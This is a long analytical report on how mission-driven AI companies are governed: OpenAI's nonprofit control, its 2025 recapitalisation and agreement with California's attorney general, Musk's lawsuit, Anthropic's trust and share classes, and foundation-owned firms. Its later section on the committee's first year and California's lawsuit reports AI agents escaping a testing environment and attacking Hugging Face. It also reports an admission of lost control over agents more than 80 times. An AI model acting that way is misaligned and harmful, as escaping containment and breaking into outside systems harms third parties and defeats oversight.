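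Almost nobody else can sue. In California, the main exceptions are the charity, its directors and officers, people with a contractual or property right in its assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises. Donors who attached no conditions to their gifts have usually given up any say over them. The rule protects charities from repeated lawsuits by people with conflicting aims, but it leaves enforcement to one public office with many other duties. The attorney general may also have political reasons to act or to hold back.

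Outsiders can still lobby that office. In January 2025, a group of Californian foundations and nonprofits argued in the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) that OpenAI held its assets in charitable trust and that its planned restructuring endangered them. In April, about 60 groups petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring, a formal step that would oblige him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), though not to agree.

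### The nonprofit and its capped-profit subsidiary

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its backers pledged $1 billion but gave far less. OpenAI has said it received under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

Training large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million stake earned $3 billion, for example, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. The cap would take effect only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, which its founders thought AGI might make possible.

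The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the investment terms warned investors that the mission came before their profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, but it had no seat on the board.

### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who did not work at the company. A majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive or remove a director, and no investor had a vote.

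On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

The directors did not need anyone's permission to dismiss Altman. Some investors considered suing, but they had accepted terms that put the mission first. The board had much less control over the staff and computing power that OpenAI needed to operate. Microsoft supplied the computing power and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed their letter.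 Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

By the end of Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

The mission gave the directors a reason to yield. If nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, the charity would have controlled an empty company, and Microsoft, an ordinary for-profit company, would have built the same technology with no charity controlling it. Toner reportedly told executives that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. That could be true if the collapse stopped dangerous work, but most of the work would have continued elsewhere.

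The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. Sutskever later testified in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The board did not publish it, so employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and an accusation without details. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

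A board that stopped a dangerous model and published its reasons might therefore keep more of its staff. But it would still be vulnerable if employees could move together to a richer company that already had rights to the technology.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

In 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Jennings opened a review that October and hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent adviser. Bonta conducted his own review. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this change partly to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. They later told OpenAI's board that the revised plan was still subject to review, according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*

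Civic groups, former employees and Musk were also putting pressure on the company, so the attorneys general deserve only part of the credit. But OpenAI especially needed to avoid a lawsuit from either state, which could have delayed the restructuring and the investment that depended on it. The attorneys general had more leverage before the deal closed than they would have had afterwards.

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which made the charity one of the richest in the world, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

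In return, the charity gave up its claim to everything above the cap. Let C be the most that investors could have received under the old caps, and V the total that OpenAI eventually earns for its owners. In a simplified version of the old structure, the charity would have received V − C once V exceeded C, and little before then. Under the new structure it receives 0.26 × V, or less if the company issues more shares. The old terms are better for the charity when V − C > 0.26 × V, or when V is more than about 1.35 times C.

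If C and V were both $1 trillion, the charity would have received nothing under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. If V were $5 trillion instead, it would have received $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The charity therefore gains from the change if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but loses if AGI makes it far richer than that. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would reduce that loss.

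OpenAI says the nonprofit remains in control and now has money to spend before AGI arrives. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, calls it a major loss for the public but considers the nonprofit's remaining authority over safety essential.

### Whose interests count on safety

The California Department of Justice's 28-clause *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains Bonta's conditions. Delaware obtained very similar commitments before stating that it would not object.

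Under clause 2, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, through a special class of shares called Class N. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not say that only the Foundation can do so, and Not For Private Gain describes this power as non-exclusive. Clause 3 gives the company the same mission as the Foundation, and clause 4 requires it to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to assist a rival in some circumstances.

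Clause 8 changes the directors' duties most. On safety and security issues, the company's board may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On everything else, the board applies the usual three-way balance of a public benefit corporation (PBC).

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases, and postponing its release would cost $500 million. If the directors are considering a delay because the model might also help someone make a pathogen, they must ignore the $500 million. If they are considering it because the model needs computers that could earn more elsewhere, they may weigh the money against the patients' interests. The memorandum does not define safety and security issues, and OpenAI has not published its own interpretation, according to Not For Private Gain. A duty to consider only the mission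 also does not always favour caution, since directors might believe that an early release would benefit humanity most.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors within the Foundation. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and a contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety. It can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

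The committee can stop a release, but these clauses do not let it order one or make the company continue with a useful product. Its powers could help people at risk from a dangerous model, but not users of a safe model that OpenAI had dropped for commercial reasons.

Clause 13 might help those users. It requires the company to give the Foundation free, reasonable access to its research, intellectual property, models and staff when the Foundation needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If OpenAI shelved the diagnostic model, the Foundation could argue that it needed the model for its health work and ask the company to help run it. Any such arrangement must also preserve the value of the intellectual property, which could rule out giving the model away. But only the Foundation can make the request, and most of its directors also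 sit on the board that would have shelved the model.

### Notice and remedies

Some decisions require the Foundation's written approval, notice to California's attorney general, or both.

| Decision | Foundation's role | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Change the company's mission | Written approval | 21 days |
| Sell the company or its material assets | Written approval | 21 days if control changes |
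| Let other shares vote for directors | Written approval | 21 days |
| Amend the company's governance guidelines | Written approval | None specified |
| Make material changes to the safety committee's authority | Decided by its own board | In advance, with no set period |
| Stop developing or selling a product | None specified | None specified |

Bonta can use the 21 days to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court before the change takes effect, but they do not give him a veto. Clause 18 requires senior people from the company to be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee to be available twice a year. Delaware separately receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

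The memorandum sets no penalty. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the agreement. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to honour a commitment.

Bonta may also have the more drastic option of challenging the restructuring itself. In clauses 22 and 28, he agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out no material facts. If OpenAI misled him, he could argue that he is free to object. But investors have since bought shares relying on the new structure, so a court would probably be reluctant to undo it.

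When he announced the agreement, Bonta said the concessions he had secured would ensure that charitable assets were used for their intended purpose and that safety would be a priority (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded its competitor xAI, tried to enforce the original purpose himself. He sued in California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. His central claim was that his donations of about $38 million formed a charitable trust because he had given them on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a charity. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking that trust and enriching themselves, with Microsoft's help.

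The claim that Musk's gifts came with conditions was important because a donor who set none would probably have had no standing to sue. OpenAI replied that it had promised no such thing, that Musk had supported creating a for-profit company, and that he was trying to damage a competitor.

In January 2026, Musk's side estimated the defendants' wrongful gains at between $79 billion and $134 billion, and some later reports put his claim at about $150 billion. Before the trial, he asked for the money to go to OpenAI's charity instead of to him. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and reverse the restructuring.

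On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it and rejected his claims. The court therefore never decided whether his donations created a trust, whether OpenAI's restructuring breached it, or whether Microsoft was partly responsible. Musk said he would appeal. An appeals court would probably have to consider the time limit first, so even if Musk won, the case might only return to the trial court for a decision on those questions.

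Time limits on lawsuits are especially awkward when a charity changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, accepted much larger investments over the following years, and removed the profit cap in 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 might have been told that the nonprofit was still in control and had done no harm, while one who waited until the harm was obvious risked suing too late. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a claim for breach of a charitable trust, which is another reason enforcement depends so much on that office.

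The trial also revealed information that neither attorney general had made public. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, used it in a letter to Bonta that May. The coalition cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, and questioned whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It also said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts during Bonta's review, and asked him to revisit the agreement and commission an independent valuation of the charity's assets.

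### The first year under the agreement

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have at least one Foundation director besides Kolter who does not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Clause 14 refers to a "current" director of the Foundation, which could mean someone already on its board in 2025. But Delaware's commitment requires only that two directors not serve on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment satisfies it.

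The other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards. If they approve a risky decision at the company, they must then judge it again for the charity. Clause 21 requires annual training on their separate duties, which may help them recognise a conflict but doesn't remove it. An advantage of the overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings know more about its plans than outsiders would. But a director can have much of that information without a vote on the company's board, as Kolter can through his right to attend its meetings.

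Some directors have business interests of their own. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in October 2026, the company signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to look into the deal. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Clause 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides whether a business relationship could compromise a director's judgment.

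EyesOnOpenAI almost certainly wrote the report card. The document refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its authors' own work, and it quotes a line about weak safeguards for independent oversight that nearly matches the coalition's summary of its letter. The coalition had campaigned against the restructuring from the start, so the grades come from an opponent. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, which is a fair assessment of the number of separate directors.

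Some evidence also suggests that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in Musk's trial that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed when or why the committee intervened. It also found no public sign that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had its own staff.

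The committee's oversight faced a harder test in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the model testing but decided they did not need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, staff fixed it and resumed testing three days later. The company learned that its agents were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI later paused some of its work.

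It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Clause 8 requires directors to consider only the mission, but engineers made many of the important choices in this case, and directors cannot apply that rule to decisions that never reach the board. The committee is now overseeing OpenAI's investigation.

*Not For Private Gain*'s clause-by-clause review, published shortly before Christiano's appointment, shows how little outsiders can check. Of the first 16 clauses, it rated five as compliant and five as only presumed compliant. It listed three as possible breaches, including the rule on safety decisions and the duty to give the Foundation enough resources. It rated the other three as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The contracts that set out the committee's right of approval and the company's support for the Foundation are not public.

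In December 2025 the Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 nonprofits, and in March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September, so $1 billion is about 0.5 percent of that. A private foundation of that size would have to spend about 5 percent a year, or $10 billion. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because most of the Foundation's wealth is in unlisted shares, and selling them would reduce its stake in the company. The Foundation may also have lacked the staff to spend much more, since it made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive in September.

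OpenAI's earlier tax filings described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and critics also objected when a later filing left out "safely". The report card treats this as removing safety from the mission, while *Not For Private Gain* treats the mission as unchanged. The memorandum supports the second view, because clause 3 refers to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, not its tax forms. The new wording may still reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it did not change the directors' legal duties.

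### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office investigated the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and the company.

In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous. He writes that the company recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the regular meetings and "timely information" promised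 in clause 18 did not give his office what it needed.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

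The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which Bonta could also use against a company that no charity controls. These laws have practical advantages over the memorandum, because unfair-competition law allows civil penalties and he could win a nuisance claim without proving that any director neglected the charity's mission.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the conduct he describes. The Foundation, the charity whose assets he is supposed to protect, has a 26 percent stake in the company, so it would indirectly bear about $260 million of every $1 billion the company paid. An order to test models more safely would also cost money, but it would directly serve the Foundation's mission.

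## Control by a trust and by founders: Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has never belonged to a charity, so no attorney general protects its mission the way Bonta and Jennings are supposed to protect OpenAI's. Its seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic the next year. They made it a public benefit corporation (PBC) and later gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the power to choose most of the company's directors. The trust's five seats are for people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the founders now also control a special share that outvotes all other shareholders on most matters.

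### A shareholder with no money at stake

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said it did not think the public benefit corporation form was enough, because shareholders still choose the directors and companies often pay directors in shares. Members of the public harmed by AI have no similar influence over directors. Anthropic expected those harms to be unusually large, and it wanted most of its directors to answer to someone who would consider them.

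Anthropic therefore created a trust to be what it called a different kind of stockholder. The trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Legally it is a purpose trust, so the trustees must pursue a stated purpose and have no particular beneficiaries. The purpose matches the one in Anthropic's charter, and the trustees must use their powers to make the company keep the three-way balance that the law requires of a PBC.

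Morley and colleagues, the company's outside lawyers on the project, wrote that the trust would gain power gradually, electing one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. It described the arrangement as an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms. They elect their successors but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

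The trustees have no direct say over products. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's listing documents expressly deny them authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot order Anthropic to release a model or veto a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. They can replace the directors they appoint with people who might do these things, but those directors, like any others, owe their duties to the company and do not have to follow the trustees' instructions.

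Advance notice gives the trustees some chance to act in time. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic must warn the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else or before a majority of its shares changes hands. An earlier version of the charter set the notice period for a large share transfer at five calendar days, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Five days might be enough for the trustees to call the directors, but it would be a short time to find new ones.

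### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock, of which only Class A was for sale.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders | One per share, at most 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
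| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1 percent on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the holders of Class F and Class A stock elect the other three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders' 50.1 percent is enough to decide those three elections. Two founders sit on the board: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair.

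Without Class F, the founders would have had a small minority of the votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their Class A holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares. That is roughly 10 percent of the company, since *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the 846.8 million shares held by Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund at about 5 percent. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company but still 50.1 percent of the vote. Issuing more Class A stock would not dilute that vote either.

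Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, so four people who own about 6 percent of the company between them can decide most shareholder votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, reports that some decisions need more than a majority. If the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, so only then do public shareholders have real influence.

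The Public Benefit Fund's stake would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing. The OpenAI Foundation has both a large stake in its company and the power to appoint the board. At Anthropic, the fund holds non-voting shares, while a separate trust has votes but no share in the profits. The trustees have no grant programme that depends on the share price, which removes one temptation to put profit first. But the trust also has no large endowment to pay for staff or outside experts.

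Anthropic warned investors that this structure could produce decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests and business performance", and that pursuing its public benefit could mean delaying or abandoning business opportunities. For example, according to the filing, Anthropic chose not to develop image and video generators, although they looked commercially attractive, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. Customers who wanted those products could buy them from other companies. If only Anthropic could have made them, those customers would have had no more say than the users of the Argus II.

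### When the trust's directors and the founders disagree

Suppose one of Anthropic's most profitable models turns out to be unusually good at helping criminals break into computer systems. The trust's four directors want to withdraw it, but the founders think better filters would be enough. The four would win a board vote four to three. Shareholders do not vote on whether to sell a particular product, so the founders could not use the Class F share to reverse the decision. They could not use it to remove the four directors either, because only the trust can do that.

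This assumes that the trust has filled all its seats and that its directors agree. In early October 2026, according to loops, it had filled only three of the four. A vote along the same lines would have been tied, and the founders would have won because the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. With a full board, the founders need to persuade only one of the trust's directors to win. The trustees could replace a director who changed sides, but first they would have to learn about the dispute.

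The founders might also threaten to leave. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman out of the company in 2023, and a board that withdrew Anthropic's best-selling model might face the same threat. Anthropic's founders would risk losing their votes by leaving, because a founder who quits can be removed from the company that holds the Class F share, and the share starts to lapse if fewer than three founders remain. But the threat would still be serious, because the founders would keep their votes for many months after a mass resignation, while Anthropic would lose their labour at once.

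Now suppose the founders want to withdraw the model and the trust's directors want to keep selling it. Dario Amodei could probably have it switched off the same day, since he runs the company. The board could then vote four to three to restore it, and could dismiss him if he refused. The founders' best hope would be the trustees, who could remove directors they thought were putting revenue before the mission. Their decision might depend on how well they understood the technical risk.

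Outsiders have no formal part in either dispute. Neither a customer who relied on the model nor the victim of a computer crime it made easier could challenge the company's decision through the trust. Now that Anthropic is listed, a shareholder with $2 million worth of shares could sue over the PBC balance, but the court would defer to an informed board in both cases.

### Who can remove the trust

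Anthropic said in 2023 that most changes to the trust would need the trustees' consent. It also described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without that consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. Morley and colleagues present the failsafe as protection for shareholders against the trustees. In principle, investors could also use it to remove the trust, which is supposed to resist them.

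The charter seemed to give the trust more protection. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch analysed an earlier version of the charter and found that Class T stock would exist until the trust agreed to convert it. The charter contained supermajority thresholds, including one of 85 percent of the general voting power, but AI Lab Watch could not reconcile them with Anthropic's description of the failsafe. It suggested that Anthropic might have been describing the separate trust agreement, which the company had not published.

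In October 2026, loops found nothing in the latest charter that allowed other shareholders to override the trust, and reached the same conclusion about where the power must be. Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement or a voting agreement that might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways. loops thought the listing might lead to the publication of both documents.

Anthropic then changed its share structure for the listing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, read the filing and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would presumably vote through Class E shares, which carry votes on certain protections and little else. If he is right, the founders' 50.1 percent is not enough on its own. The founders and employees would also need a route that bypasses the board, as the failsafe did, because in Delaware the board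 normally has to propose a charter amendment, and the trust's four directors could refuse.

That could make the employees' votes decisive in a serious conflict. Mowshowitz notes that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more weight to people who have agreed to give up some of their wealth, and who may care more about the mission than most shareholders do. Still, their chosen charities will receive more if the share price rises. Employees also work for the founders every day, and many may never have met a trustee.

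The founders' control can end before the trust's does. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes back the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. Class A holders would then elect the directors the trust does not choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would begin serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a buyer to replace the board quickly.

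Class T has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that it ends or passes to someone who does not share the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, although nobody independent would choose most of the directors.

### The trust's record

Nearly all of the trust's publicly known actions are appointments. It put the software executive Jay Kreps on the board, and later Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, records that Anthropic announced with that appointment that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board. Kreps resigned in May, leaving trust appointees in three of the six occupied seats. By elimination, loops worked out that the third is Chris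 Liddell, a former White House official.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 AI Lab Watch post, argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything Anthropic's shareholders disliked. The appointments since then do not show whether it can, because investors would probably have welcomed a Netflix founder and the head of a large drug company anyway. But the power to remove directors may affect their behaviour even if no one uses it. Directors who answered to the trust may have found it easier to support Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, though there is no public evidence that the trustees asked for the restriction.

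Only one of the trust's first five trustees remains, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. Two of the original five had close ties to AI safety: Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND. In late October, Shah served with Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was vacant.

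Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and its membership supports his view. The trustees are well qualified to judge whether an executive is honest or a board is doing its job, but without independent technical advice they may find it harder to tell whether a model is too dangerous to sell.

### Protection from the market, and from everyone else

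The main argument for the structure is that it protects a costly decision from investors. At an ordinary company, shareholders who objected to withdrawing a profitable model could elect new directors or sell to a buyer who would bring it back. Anthropic's public shareholders can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders and have no say over the trust's four seats. A hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share would still have less than half of the general votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company warned investors that the arrangement could obstruct an unwanted takeover.

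Dividing power between the founders and the trustees also offers some protection against bad judgment. The founders understand the technology but have most of their wealth in the company, though they intend to give much of it away. The trustees have no such stake, and they can replace most of the board if the founders lose sight of the mission. A paper discussed by Fortune (2026) considers Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's, but does not credit it with resolving the conflict between mission and money. It notes that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust, and treats this power as a key difference from OpenAI.

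The same protection leaves few people who can correct the founders. Nasdaq exempts a company from having an independent nominating committee if one holder or group controls the election of its directors. Anthropic qualifies as such a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board, but it has used the exemption to give a founder, Daniela Amodei, a seat on the committee and therefore a formal role in proposing directors.

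The public has even less influence. Morley and colleagues say the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. The Delaware statute they cite covers trusts with noncharitable purposes, so an attorney general has no obvious role, whereas Bonta could demand documents from OpenAI, negotiate conditions and go to court. If Anthropic's trustees neglected humanity's interests, the people best placed to sue them would be investors, who would often have benefited from the neglect. Safety laws and Anthropic's own safety policy may give outsiders other ways to influence the company, but they do not make the trustees answerable to the public.

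### Companies owned by foundations

Trusts that control a company with no intention of selling it are more common in Denmark. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left it his brewery. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, holding about 28 percent of its capital and about 77 percent of its votes. Economists call such bodies industrial foundations. These foundations have no owners, keep control of a business indefinitely, and usually spend their dividends on research or other charitable work.

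Those dividends are the main difference from Anthropic's trust. An industrial foundation has a financial reason to watch its company closely and can afford experts to help, but it also loses income when the company gives up a profitable product. The Danish Business Authority supervises these foundations, and a board needs official consent to change its foundation's purpose. No comparable public body supervises Anthropic's trustees.

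Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has done much of the research on whether foundation-owned companies behave differently. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), which he wrote with three colleagues, found that Danish foundation-owned companies survived longer, changed managers less often and borrowed less than other companies. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in investment, finance and employment. Thomsen's earlier work with Caspar Rose found that listed companies with foundation owners performed at least as well as other listed companies, which is surprising if managers need profit-seeking owners to keep them efficient.

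These studies cannot show that foundation ownership caused the difference. Founders may be more likely to give a foundation a company that is already strong, and a cautious founder may leave behind cautious managers as well as a foundation. The findings also come mostly from one small country with its own law and public supervision. A company's survival is weak evidence that it kept supplying what its customers needed, because it can last a century while dropping many of those products.

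A foundation may use its power for commercial reasons, as Novo Nordisk's did in 2025. After the company lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly, the foundation pushed for a rapid change of directors. The chair and six other independent directors left, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company's board. That autumn Novo Nordisk also closed its cell-therapy research, which included work on a treatment for type 1 diabetes, as part of a wider effort to cut costs and concentrate on its main products.

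## Contracts and licences that let others take over

A funder has the most influence over a company before handing over the money. A charity or government agency that pays for early research can insist that, if the company stops work, someone else may continue it using the company's patents, data and materials. Lawyers call this a step-in right. It doesn't interfere with the board or force anyone to run an unprofitable project. It therefore suits cases like the earlier example of devices A and B, where most of the loss arose because nobody else could run A. Most step-in rights come from contracts, but some come from statutes.

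### How an interruption licence works

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, pays companies to develop drugs for cystic fibrosis, a lung disease with relatively few patients. It offers up to tens of millions of dollars under its *Industry Award for Path to a Cure Policies and Guidelines* (2023) and expects the company to match the award. It usually pays in stages. An advisory group monitors each project, and later payments may depend on the group's approval.

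Some of the foundation's contracts also contain an interruption licence, which lets it take over a drug that the company has stopped developing. One example is the *Research, Development and Commercialization Agreement* (2012) between Proteostasis Therapeutics and the foundation's drug-development arm. An interruption occurs if the company goes 180 days in a row without "Commercially Reasonable Efforts" to develop or sell any product the contract covers. The foundation must then send written notice that names the product and gives its evidence. The company has 60 days to dispute the claim or offer an acceptable plan for resuming work. If it does neither, the foundation can use the licence, at least 240 days after work stopped, and the company must hand over its data and materials within another 60 days.

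The licence is exclusive, so the company may no longer make that drug for cystic fibrosis or other lung diseases. Without this exclusivity, a new developer would struggle to raise money, because the original company could return as a competitor once the risky work was done. The foundation pays for copying the data and takes over the patent costs. The contract also binds anyone who buys the rights to the drug, and it invokes a section of US bankruptcy law that lets a licensee keep its rights if a bankrupt owner tries to cancel the contract.

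The weakest part is the definition of reasonable efforts. The contract compares the company with others of similar size that have products of "similar commercial potential". If most companies would drop a drug with such a small market, Proteostasis could argue that dropping it was reasonable. It could also shelve a promising drug while working on another, since an interruption occurs only if it neglects all the covered products at once. The protection also ends with the first commercial sale. A licence on these terms would not have helped people with an Argus II, because Second Sight had been selling the implant for years when it stopped.

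The Milken Institute's *Foundation Agreement with Biotechnology/Pharmaceutical Company* (2020), a template for smaller awards, does more to keep the charity informed. The company reports every three months during the funded programme and every year afterwards. The annual reports end when the product goes on sale or the company abandons it solely because the science failed, so a company that stops for commercial reasons must keep reporting. The charity can also end the agreement if the company misses a milestone by more than 90 days and doesn't correct this within 30 days of a warning.

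Under the same template, the charity can choose a payment instead of the licence. It then receives the greater of an agreed multiple of its award or the award plus interest. Money may be more useful than the rights to a drug that nobody else wants to develop, but it helps patients only if the charity spends it on something better.

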